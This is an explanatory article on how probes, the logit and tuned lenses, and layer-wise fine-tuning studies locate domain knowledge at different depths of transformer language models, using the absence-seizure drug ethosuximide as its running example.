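# Where domain knowledge lives in the layers of a language model, and what that means for fine-tuning

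## What would it mean for domain knowledge to sit at a certain depth?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers and make their prediction after the last one. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, has 18 layers, while OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so different layers can learn to do different things.

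Saying that domain knowledge sits at a certain depth can mean several things, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about another. A common view is that the middle layers do most of the computation specific to a field such as medicine or law, and that the last layers only turn the result into words. If this is right, a hospital could adapt a model by training only its middle layers, and a developer who wanted to remove dangerous biological knowledge would know roughly which weights to change.

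### One prompt, from tokens to a drug name

A model given the prompt "The first-line drug for absence seizures is" should continue with "ethosuximide". Absence seizures are brief lapses of awareness, most common in children. *Treating epileptic seizures in children, young people and adults*, from England's clinical guideline body NICE, recommends offering ethosuximide first. The review *Therapeutic Options for Childhood Absence Epilepsy* describes a trial of 453 children that supports this choice. After 16 weeks, ethosuximide and valproate had stopped seizures in similar shares of children (53% and 58%), compared with 29% for lamotrigine, but valproate caused attention problems more often.

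A model that has encoded only that the prompt is about epilepsy could easily produce the wrong drug name. For generalised tonic-clonic seizures, which involve convulsions, NICE recommends lamotrigine, levetiracetam or sodium valproate. It also warns that carbamazepine, another epilepsy drug, may make absence seizures worse.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model probably splits a rare drug name into several tokens too. It then turns each token into a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. Each vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

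A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network. The attention block moves information from earlier positions to later ones. At the word "is", for example, it can bring in what earlier layers computed at "absence" and "seizures". The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLP blocks as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

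One of the first things a model does is join word fragments into words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studied this by splitting English words that a model normally receives whole. In Llama 2-7B, attention in a very early layer carried a signal from the first fragment to the last, and the same layer's MLP block combined the two. Across twelve models, the process was concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers. When it failed, the word's meaning was lost. After "advance" and "d", for example, the model's predictions included "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft". The experiments left out words that models always receive in pieces, so applying the result to "ethosuximide" is an extrapolation.

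Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. Each layer performs an addition:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Over all $L$ layers, this gives the residual sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the original token. The final output step rescales $h_L$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That yields a score for each token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

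$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where LN is the rescaling. If all goes well, the most probable token is the first fragment of "ethosuximide". The model appends that fragment to the prompt and runs through the whole stack again to get the next one. A measurement at the last word of the prompt therefore concerns only the start of the drug's name.

### Why "stored at layer 30" is ambiguous

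In older kinds of network, each layer replaced the previous layer's output, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, whereas a transformer layer adds to that output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that, as a result, information one layer writes into the residual stream persists until a later layer deletes it.

Suppose the MLP block at layer 30 of an 80-layer model writes a vector standing for the drug ethosuximide. That vector remains a term in the sum at every layer from 30 to 80. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations (the vectors it computes) at one layer. A probe might recover the drug equally well at layers 30, 50 and 70, so its success at layer 70 doesn't show that layer 70 helped produce the answer. *From Detection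 to Refusal* (2026) describes the same persistence for signals from single attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and single neurons.

The layer at which the probe first succeeds is a better clue, but an imperfect one, because that layer builds on earlier ones. Layer 30 could respond to "absence seizures" only because earlier layers had joined the fragments of "seizures" and attached "absence" to them. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information to clear space, by writing the negative of what they read, so a fact could be readable at layer 30 and gone by layer 60.

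The word "stored" also blurs the difference between weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, and activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. If the link between absence seizures and ethosuximide is in the weights of layer 30, a probe on activations will find its effects from layer 30 onwards, but editing the link requires changing weights.

### What counts as a domain

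Language researchers have never agreed on what a domain is. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls the term overloaded, because people use it for topic, genre, style, medium and even language. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020), a survey, suggests the term "variety" instead. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) examines two properties, genre and topic.

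Questions about depth require a narrower definition of a domain, as a subject area with its own vocabulary, facts and methods, such as medicine, law or mathematics. A language such as French, a task format such as multiple choice, and a style such as the clipped phrasing of a hospital note don't count as domains, because the fact about ethosuximide can appear in any of them.

Subject and format are also fairly independent in ordinary text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. The overlap between the two labels was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means complete independence. Experiments on models can easily lose this independence, for example if all the medical texts are exam questions and all the legal texts are court rulings. A layer that responds differently to the two sets may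 then be reacting to the answer options rather than the subject. A fair comparison keeps the format fixed while the subject changes.

Domains also differ in how much reasoning they require. Completing the ethosuximide prompt is mostly recall, while a legal argument from precedent takes several steps. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons that predict a model's false answers vary by subject. It considers two possible explanations, separate stores of facts and separate reasoning pathways, and the term "domain-specific computation" covers both.

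### Knowing a fact and recognising its subject

A model can detect that a text is medical without being able to answer the question in it. In the example prompt, the words "drug" and "seizures" are enough to identify the subject, but not to choose between ethosuximide and carbamazepine.

In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) provide an example of recognition. They recorded several models' activations on questions from mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities, before the models produced any answer. The spread of the activations differed by subject, in a similar way across the generative models. A model that got every answer wrong could show the same pattern, so the result does not show that the models know the subjects, despite the paper's title.

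Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested something close to both abilities. In one task, a model saw a term in a hospital note and chose its definition from five options. In the other, it judged whether the term was jargon in that context, a narrower question than whether the text is medical. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the right definition 76.1% of the time (chance is 20%) but scored only 58.8% on the jargon task (chance is 50%). A version fine-tuned on medical text did slightly worse on definitions (74.1%) and clearly worse on jargon (53.1%), largely because it labelled too many ordinary terms as jargon.

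The same study shows that results about depth are easy to misread. Because the final state is a sum, Keng and Sun could split the score of each possible answer into a contribution from every attention head and MLP block. On the definition task, the components that did best on their own were in layers 17–31, the upper half of the model, and lower layers contributed almost nothing. But the method counts only what a component adds directly to the score of an answer letter. If a block at layer 10 retrieved the meaning of a term and left it in the residual stream for a later layer to match with "C", the method would not count the earlier block's contribution.

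### Fine-tuning, continued pretraining and LoRA

A developer builds a general model by pretraining it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, the data are prompts paired with desired responses, such as a question about absence seizures with an answer that names ethosuximide. The training procedure measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, adjusting weights in those the developer has allowed to change. As few as 1,000 well-chosen examples can train a pretrained model to follow instructions.

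Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token, as in the original pretraining, but on text from the new domain, such as medical journals, textbooks and guidelines. The model usually sees far more text than in supervised fine-tuning, and has to learn the field's vocabulary, facts and habits from running prose rather than from set questions and answers. Developers often do this first and then fine-tune on questions and answers, so comparing the finished "medical model" with the original is not enough to tell which stage caused a change.

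LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, and their shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 32 adjusts about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) used that rank to adapt Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to finance, with 200,000 examples based on news headlines. Developers commonly add LoRA matrices to every layer, but they can also add them to only a few, which gives researchers a simple way to compare the effects of training at different depths.

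### The middle-layer claim

Some experiments support the idea that layers at different depths do different work. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) deleted and swapped layers and proposed four stages: joining fragments into words, building up features from context, turning those features into candidate predictions, and sharpening the final prediction. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) summarises the usual three-part view, with abstract features in the middle, and notes earlier evidence that middle MLP blocks are decisive for recalling facts. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) describes the last layers as mapping content to tokens and keeping the text coherent.

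Applied to domains, this picture turns into three claims:

1. Domain-specific computation peaks in the middle layers.
2. Late layers do the same work for every domain.
3. Training and safety interventions should therefore target the middle layers.

Testing this requires a definition of "middle". *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as everything between 20% and 80% of depth, so the first fifth of the layers is early and the last fifth is late. In an 80-layer model, layer 40 is at 50% depth. This middle range is so wide that a peak placed at random would fall in it three times out of five, so a single study that finds a peak there is modest support.

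Either claim could be false while the other is true. Medical computation could peak at 50% depth while late layers still did some work specific to medicine, perhaps choosing between drug names that begin with the same fragment. Or the late layers could be fully generic while the domain-specific work happened early. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports findings that seem to count against both claims. In a model whose layers contain several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, the first and last layers mattered most for factual questions, and the specialised experts were in the later layers. But the "domains" tested were arithmetic, language and factual knowledge, with country capitals as the facts, so the findings do not carry over directly to medicine and law. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that which layers mattered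 depended on the task, the metric and the model, which is a more general reason for caution.

The advice to target the middle layers could be wrong even if the description of the layers is right. Barez and colleagues stress that confirming that a mechanism produces a behaviour does not guarantee reliable control over it. Changing the middle layers might disturb other abilities that share the same weights, or later layers might compensate for the change.

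### Four senses of "where"

Different experiments answer different questions about depth. The last column of this table describes an invented 80-layer model that completes the ethosuximide prompt correctly.

| Sense | Typical experiment | Result in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Where knowledge is readable | Train a probe on each layer's activations | The probe names the right drug most accurately at layer 60 |
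| Where the model uses it | Remove a layer, or swap in activations from another prompt, and see whether the answer changes | Removing layers 28–34 does the most damage |
| Where training changes the model | Compare the weights or activations before and after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on hospital letters changes layers 74–80 the most |
| Where a change works best | Train or edit only certain layers and test the result | Training layers 8–16 is the best way to teach the model about a new drug |

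These results are compatible. Layers 28–34 retrieve the drug. Later layers strengthen that signal and suppress competing drugs, so the probe can identify the drug most easily at layer 60. Learning to imitate the hospital letters' distinctive house style mostly changes the layers nearest the output. The new drug's unfamiliar name is split into fragments, and once early layers learn to join them, the existing middle layers can process it like any other drug. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could place the model's medical knowledge at 75%, 39%, 96% or 15% of depth, depending on the experiment.

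The distinction between what can be read from a model's layers and what the model uses is well established. Lincroft and colleagues use it to divide the field's methods into those that observe a model's internal state and those that intervene on it. Less attention has gone to whether the layers that training changes most are also the layers where changes work best. Zhao and colleagues found a mismatch. Supervised fine-tuning altered the last layers most, yet OLMo2-7B, an open model, solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when they trained only middle layers, compared with 28% after standard LoRA across all layers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the largest shifts in the middle layers instead. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns learning to follow instructions and the other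 concerns adapting to new domains.

Studies of medical knowledge sometimes combine these senses of depth. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, examined five models with four methods and merged the results into maps of where each model "stores" medical knowledge. For Llama 3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the map puts drugs at layers 15–45 and diseases at layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37. The four methods measure different things. Clustering the activations shows what is readable, while removing layers and swapping activations show what the model uses. The fourth method measures how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in each layer's weights, which is closer to measuring where training would act. Marinescu and colleagues argue that using several methods together gives more confidence in the location, which would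 follow if the methods measured the same thing. They also offer the maps as a guide to which layers future work should target for fine-tuning, unlearning or de-biasing, although none of the four methods measures how well a change at those layers would work.

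## At what depth can a domain be read from a model's activations?

Readability is the easiest of these properties to test, because a researcher can measure it without changing the model. The standard tool is a linear probe. To find where a model separates medical text from legal text, a researcher would:

1. Run a few thousand labelled texts through the model and save the residual stream after each layer.
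2. Reduce each text to one vector per layer, either by taking the vector at the last token or by averaging the vectors of all the tokens (mean pooling).
3. Train a separate linear classifier on the vectors from each layer.
4. Test each classifier on new texts, and plot its accuracy against relative depth.

The classifier at layer $\ell$ computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is now the vector for the whole text. Training adjusts only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each row of $W_\ell$ is a direction in the space of activations, so the probe works only if medical and legal texts differ along such directions. The logit lens is a related method that uses the model's own output step instead of a trained classifier.

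A classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In their study of four domains, Hipolito Garcia and colleagues used 7,358 exam questions, of which 2,528 were biomedical. A classifier that always answered "biomedical" would be right 34% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the domains were equally represented.

Later layers can't add information about the text's subject, even when a probe's accuracy rises with depth, because the model computes every activation from the text. If accuracy is low at layer 5 and high at layer 20, the information was already there at layer 5, but in a form the probe couldn't use or at a token position the researcher didn't check.

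### What control tasks rule out

A flexible enough classifier can learn almost any set of labels, so a high score may reflect the power of the probe more than the content of the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave each word a random label, so that "seizure" might always be a 3 and "drug" always a 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them. The useful measure is then the gap between the two scores:

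$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and had higher selectivity, which is a good reason to keep probes simple. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features. Selectivity is an imperfect measure, however, because accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights.

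Control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn random labels, are less useful for domains than for words. A probe can memorise a random label for each word and apply it in new text, because words recur. A domain label belongs to a whole text, so no probe could predict random labels for texts it has never seen. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this on a parity task, which involves tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes were at least 99.97% accurate with the real labels, but averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% when the labels were shuffled across sequences. A domain probe would pass this test just as easily if it detected only the word "patient".

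Selectivity also doesn't measure whether the model uses the information, because a probe can learn to predict the label from a direction that no later layer uses.

### Domain traces in four small models

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues measured the spread of activations in Gemma-2B and in three models with 32 layers: Phi-3-mini-3.8B, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each question they took the vector at the last token and reduced it, at every layer, to a single number, the standard deviation of its $d$ entries:

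$$\sigma_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(h_{\ell,i}-\mu_\ell)^2}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the mean of the entries. The study calls the plot of these values against layer number a trace. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and from separate collections of school mathematics problems, medical exam questions, court rulings and philosophy articles.

Traces from the same domain tended to cluster in the four generative models, but not in DeBERTa, an older kind of model that reads text in both directions. Even in the generative models, mathematics and biomedicine overlapped, especially in Gemma-2B, and in Llama2-7B only law was clearly separate. Fine-tuned versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama2-7B mostly kept the pattern of the original models.

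The evidence about depth comes from changing the wording of the prompts. In Phi-3-mini, prompt style altered the traces up to layer 16, particularly for law, and had little effect after that. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers maintain domain-specific representations. But if the mean of the entries is close to zero, $\sigma_\ell$ is just the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. It ignores the vector's direction, which a linear probe mainly relies on, and it could vary with things other than subject, such as prompt length. The result suggests that this one statistic becomes insensitive to wording at about 50% depth, but the domain itself might be readable much earlier.

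The study also tested routing each query to the most suitable model, choosing among the original Phi-3-mini and versions fine-tuned for mathematics, medicine and emotional conversation. It trained a small neural network on 4,000 questions to identify the domain from the activations of all 32 layers. Questions it identified as mathematics went to the mathematics version, biomedical questions to the medical version, and law and humanities questions to the original. Average accuracy on six test sets was 39.5%, a relative gain of 12.3% over the 35.2% achieved when every test set went to the model assigned to its domain.

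Almost all of the gain came from two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 56.0% on one and from 5.7% to 14.4% on the other, while medical exam questions improved by just over one point and MMLU fell by almost two. A router that recognised every mathematics problem would have sent them all to the mathematics version and scored exactly the same as the baseline. The improvement from routing on activations must therefore have come from problems sent elsewhere, not from identifying the domain more reliably.

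For the same reason, the router's results provide little evidence about the depth at which a domain can be read. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues varied how many layers the router used, counting from the first. It beat the baseline when it used at least the first 26 layers and did best with all 32. These scores measure how well the models it chose answered, not how often it identified the domain correctly.

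### Vocabulary can give the domain away

A probe can tell medical text from legal text just by picking up on words such as "seizures" or "plaintiff". In most current models, the vector at each position before the first layer depends only on the token there. Write $e_v$ for the vector of token $v$, $c_v$ for the number of times it appears, and $T$ for the length of the text. A probe with weights $w$ on the averaged input vectors then computes

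$$w \cdot \bar{h}_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_v c_v\,(w \cdot e_v)$$

A probe applied before the model has done any processing is a weighted word count. Each token has a fixed score as evidence for or against the text being medical, and the probe averages these scores. If the vocabularies of two domains differ enough, the probe will separate them.

With the last-token method, the same model could produce a very different curve. Before the first layer, the vector at the end of a question might represent only a question mark, which is the same in every domain. Accuracy would start at chance and rise as attention brought in information from earlier words. Two researchers who differed only in how they pooled the tokens might therefore disagree about whether the domain is readable at every layer or emerges with depth.

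In an extreme example from speech recognition, Kahali, Bose and colleagues (2026) probed the 12-layer encoder of Whisper-Small, which turns audio into vectors for transcription, to separate spoken medical phrases from general English speech. *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* reports F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, of at least 0.984 at every layer, including the input to the first. They call claims about an exact peak layer meaningless in this case. They also warn that the two sets of recordings differed in speakers, accents and background noise. At the input, before any encoder layer has processed the audio, these differences are a likelier explanation for the high score than medical content.

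Some properties are harder to read at certain depths. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, trained probes to identify the language of a text from one randomly chosen token in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers. Accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. They suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form shared between languages, while the last layers need information about the language to predict the next word. Domain might not become harder to read in the middle layers, since a medical fact is medical in any language. It could also be easy to read in the last layers, because the next word depends on the subject as well as the language.

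A fairer test of a domain probe would compare it with a classifier trained on word counts alone, and credit each layer only with the difference. Neither Hipolito Garcia and colleagues nor Kahali and colleagues include this baseline. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues did compare their router with a DeBERTa classifier that used only the text. The classifier scored 35.0%, almost the same as sending every test set to its assigned model, as one would expect if the text alone were enough to identify most of the domains.

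Stricter tests keep the vocabulary the same, or stay within one domain and ask which questions the model will answer correctly.

### Which layer is most useful for other tasks?

Other researchers have tested which layer's activations work best as general-purpose input to a classifier or search tool. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) compared every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking of search results. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model.

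Later studies found smaller gains or different peaks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 54,000 probes on larger and newer language models, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested many small models, mostly of the older bidirectional kind. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined how much each layer reflects meaning rather than wording.

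| Study | Models | Where quality peaked | Compared with the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT | Often near 50% depth | 2% to 16% better |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models | 50–70% depth | 2.0 to 4.1 points better, with the best component |
| Batra and colleagues | 25 models with up to 581 million parameters | Depended on task and pooling | 3.0 points better, for two-way models |
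| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and embedding models | Usually the last few layers | The very last layer was not always the best |

Odonnat and colleagues' gains depended heavily on where within a layer they placed the probe. The residual stream was about as useful at 60% depth as at the last layer, with accuracy between 1.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher. At the same depth, the rescaled vector that enters the MLP block gave gains of 2.0 to 3.5 points. That vector is the residual stream after the layer's attention block has added its output, so some of the improvement may come from the rescaling rather than from new information.

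Batra and colleagues found that the depth of the best layer depends heavily on the pooling method. With mean pooling, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs. When they used the special summary token that some models place at the start of a text, the best layer was late in 66.8% of runs. On classification tasks, the best layer was in the first third in 42.2% of runs. They tested generative models, like those behind chatbots, only on multiple-choice questions, so the classification results don't directly apply to those models.

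Skean et al. and Rizwan et al. disagree about the middle layers. Both found that a prompt's token vectors are most compressed there, meaning they vary along fewer directions. Skean et al. think this compression discards noise and keeps what is useful. Rizwan et al. found that performance dipped at 40–60% depth on classification and search, though not on clustering or reranking, and argue that meaning becomes clearest only after the compression ends. Odonnat et al., who tested models from the same Llama and Gemma families, found the best classification results near 50% depth. Different tasks and pooling could explain the conflict. Where layers differ by only a point or two, small changes in method could easily change which layer scores best.

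None of these averages measures domain knowledge. Odonnat and colleagues, for example, use tasks from 14 domains but combine them into one score per layer in their main results. A layer can be good for sorting news stories by topic and still contain little medical knowledge.

### Keeping the words the same

Rizwan and colleagues also compared sentences with similar wording but different meanings. Each test had an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reused most of the original's words. In a medical example, the original might be "the drug stops absence seizures", the paraphrase "this medicine prevents brief epileptic lapses" and the distractor "the drug causes absence seizures". A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

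With mean pooling, success at separating paraphrases from distractors often dipped in the middle layers and improved only in the later ones. Failures on the harder of the two test sets remained common even near the output. Separate probes could identify the original token most easily in the earliest layers and least easily around the middle. The middle layers had therefore lost some information about the wording without representing the meaning any better.

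This test concerns meaning rather than domain, but the same approach would work for domains. "Seizure", "arrest", "discharge" and "trial" are common in both medicine and law, so a researcher could build medical and legal sentences from largely the same vocabulary. Word counts would then do little to distinguish the two domains, so the depth at which a probe began to succeed would be more informative.

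Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, applied a similar control to names to test whether a model's activations show that it has encountered a person, company or product before. They took real names from Wikipedia and had another model invent replacements with a similar background, such as Australian-sounding names for an Australian cyclist. They checked a sample of the names against the Pile, the text their test models were trained on. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared there 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name at most twice.

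Srinivas and colleagues trained linear probes to tell real names from invented ones, using the activation at the last token of each name. They tested Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real name above a random invented one, so guessing gives 50%. Probes on models with more than 2 billion parameters scored above 90%, and the best layers were just before the middle. The invented names matched the real ones in style, which makes it less likely that the probes relied on spelling, although the invented names could still share some subtle pattern.

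A second set of probes, on the 1.4-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, predicted whether the model was about to give a specific completion, such as "Victoria" after "was born in", or a generic one, such as "a region in Australia". These probes did no better than chance in early layers, but their scores rose strongly with depth. They used the activation just before the completion, whereas the first set used the one at the name, so the two results don't compare the same position at different depths. The order still makes sense, since a model can recognise a name before it computes what to write next.

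The same study shows that a property may be readable from a model's activations without affecting its output. The activations distinguished real names from invented ones, yet the models usually gave specific answers for both. The larger models assigned more probability to a false specific answer than to a true generic one.

Recognising a name, like recognising a subject, is also not the same as knowing facts about it.

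### Predicting correct answers within one subject

A more direct test of knowledge would use only medical questions, label each one by whether the model answers it correctly, and train a probe at every layer to predict the label. The presence of medical vocabulary would no longer help the probe, because every question would contain it. Some questions are easier than others, though, so a word-count baseline would still be useful.

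*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for another shortcut. Its probes predict success from activations at different points in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Success rates differ by position in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among examples at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0.5 is the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Each task had its own probes, so recognising the task couldn't explain the difference.

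In Kahali and colleagues' speech model, probes detected a clip's domain much more reliably than its transcription accuracy. Probes separating medical from general speech scored at least 0.984 at every layer. Those separating English medical clips with few transcription errors from clips with many scored at most 0.72, at layer 2 of 12. Fine-tuning on English medical speech lowered this best score to 0.62, and further training on English and German lowered it to 0.56, close to guessing, even though the transcriptions improved. The best layer also moved from 2 to 6 and then to 11, but these positions are uncertain because each group had only 33 clips.

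## When does domain content appear in a model's intermediate predictions?

A probe can show that a layer's activations reveal the subject of a text, but not which words the model would produce from them. The logit lens fills this gap by applying the model's output step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. It requires no training:

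$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

The only difference from the model's real output is that $h_\ell$ replaces $h_L$. The residual sum shows what this leaves out:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)$$

The lens ignores whatever later layers would add. It keeps LN, the model's final rescaling, although some descriptions, including the one by Barez and colleagues, omit it. Residual vectors usually grow with depth, and softmax turns larger scores into more confident probabilities. Without the rescaling, later layers could look more certain just because their vectors are longer.

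### A three-layer example

Take an invented model with three layers and a vocabulary of only two tokens: "the" and "eth", the first fragment of "ethosuximide". The prompt is again "The first-line drug for absence seizures is". After each layer, the lens gives both tokens a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. After layer 2, for example, the probability of "eth" is

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.5}} = \frac{4.48}{7.39+4.48} \approx 0.38$$

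| After layer | Score of "the" | Score of "eth" | Probability of "the" | Probability of "eth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The drug name replaces the common word as the top prediction only at layer 3, but layer 2 already narrows the gap between their scores from 3.0 to 0.5. A researcher who recorded only the top word would miss this earlier change, which the probabilities would show.

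### What the tuned lens corrects

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the format the output step expects. Early layers often don't, and the lens then produces words that make little sense. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. It has a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which translate that layer's activations into the final layer's format:

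$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction $p_L$, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over many texts:

$$\sum_v p_L(v)\,\log\frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(v)}$$

The tuned lens can miss intermediate steps because it is trained only to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The middle layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent "spider" before the model answers "8". On prompts with such unwritten steps, the tuned lens tended to show the final output instead of the intermediate step. In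 a medical question, the missing step could be the diagnosis that determines the drug.

Gurnee and colleagues use a third method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces $h_\ell$ in the logit lens with $J_\ell h_\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens therefore picks up words the model might produce later, as well as the next word.

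### Frequent words come first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026, first released in October 2025). They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top prediction after every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early predictions. When the first layer's top prediction was a rare token, later layers replaced it almost every time.

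They call this pattern "guess-then-refine". It suggests that early layers rarely predict specialised words, but the "guess" may come from the lens rather than the model. If a layer's activations contained nothing useful about the next word, a tuned lens could minimise its training error by always predicting average word frequencies. It would then rank "the" first even if the model had made no prediction at that layer.

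Gupta and colleagues checked the tuned lens for bias in two ways. They first compared each token's average probability at intermediate layers with its average in the final output. The lens did not inflate frequent tokens, though a lens that only reproduced average frequencies would also pass this test. They then trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence on training. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, which makes a simple training artefact less likely. With the ordinary logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers instead, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to that lens's inability to decode those layers.

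The final prediction first reached the top rank at different depths for different kinds of words. Both models in this table have 32 layers, and the numbers are approximate averages.

| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | Layer 20 | Layer 20 |
| Answer to a factual question, one token long | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
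| First token of a longer factual answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

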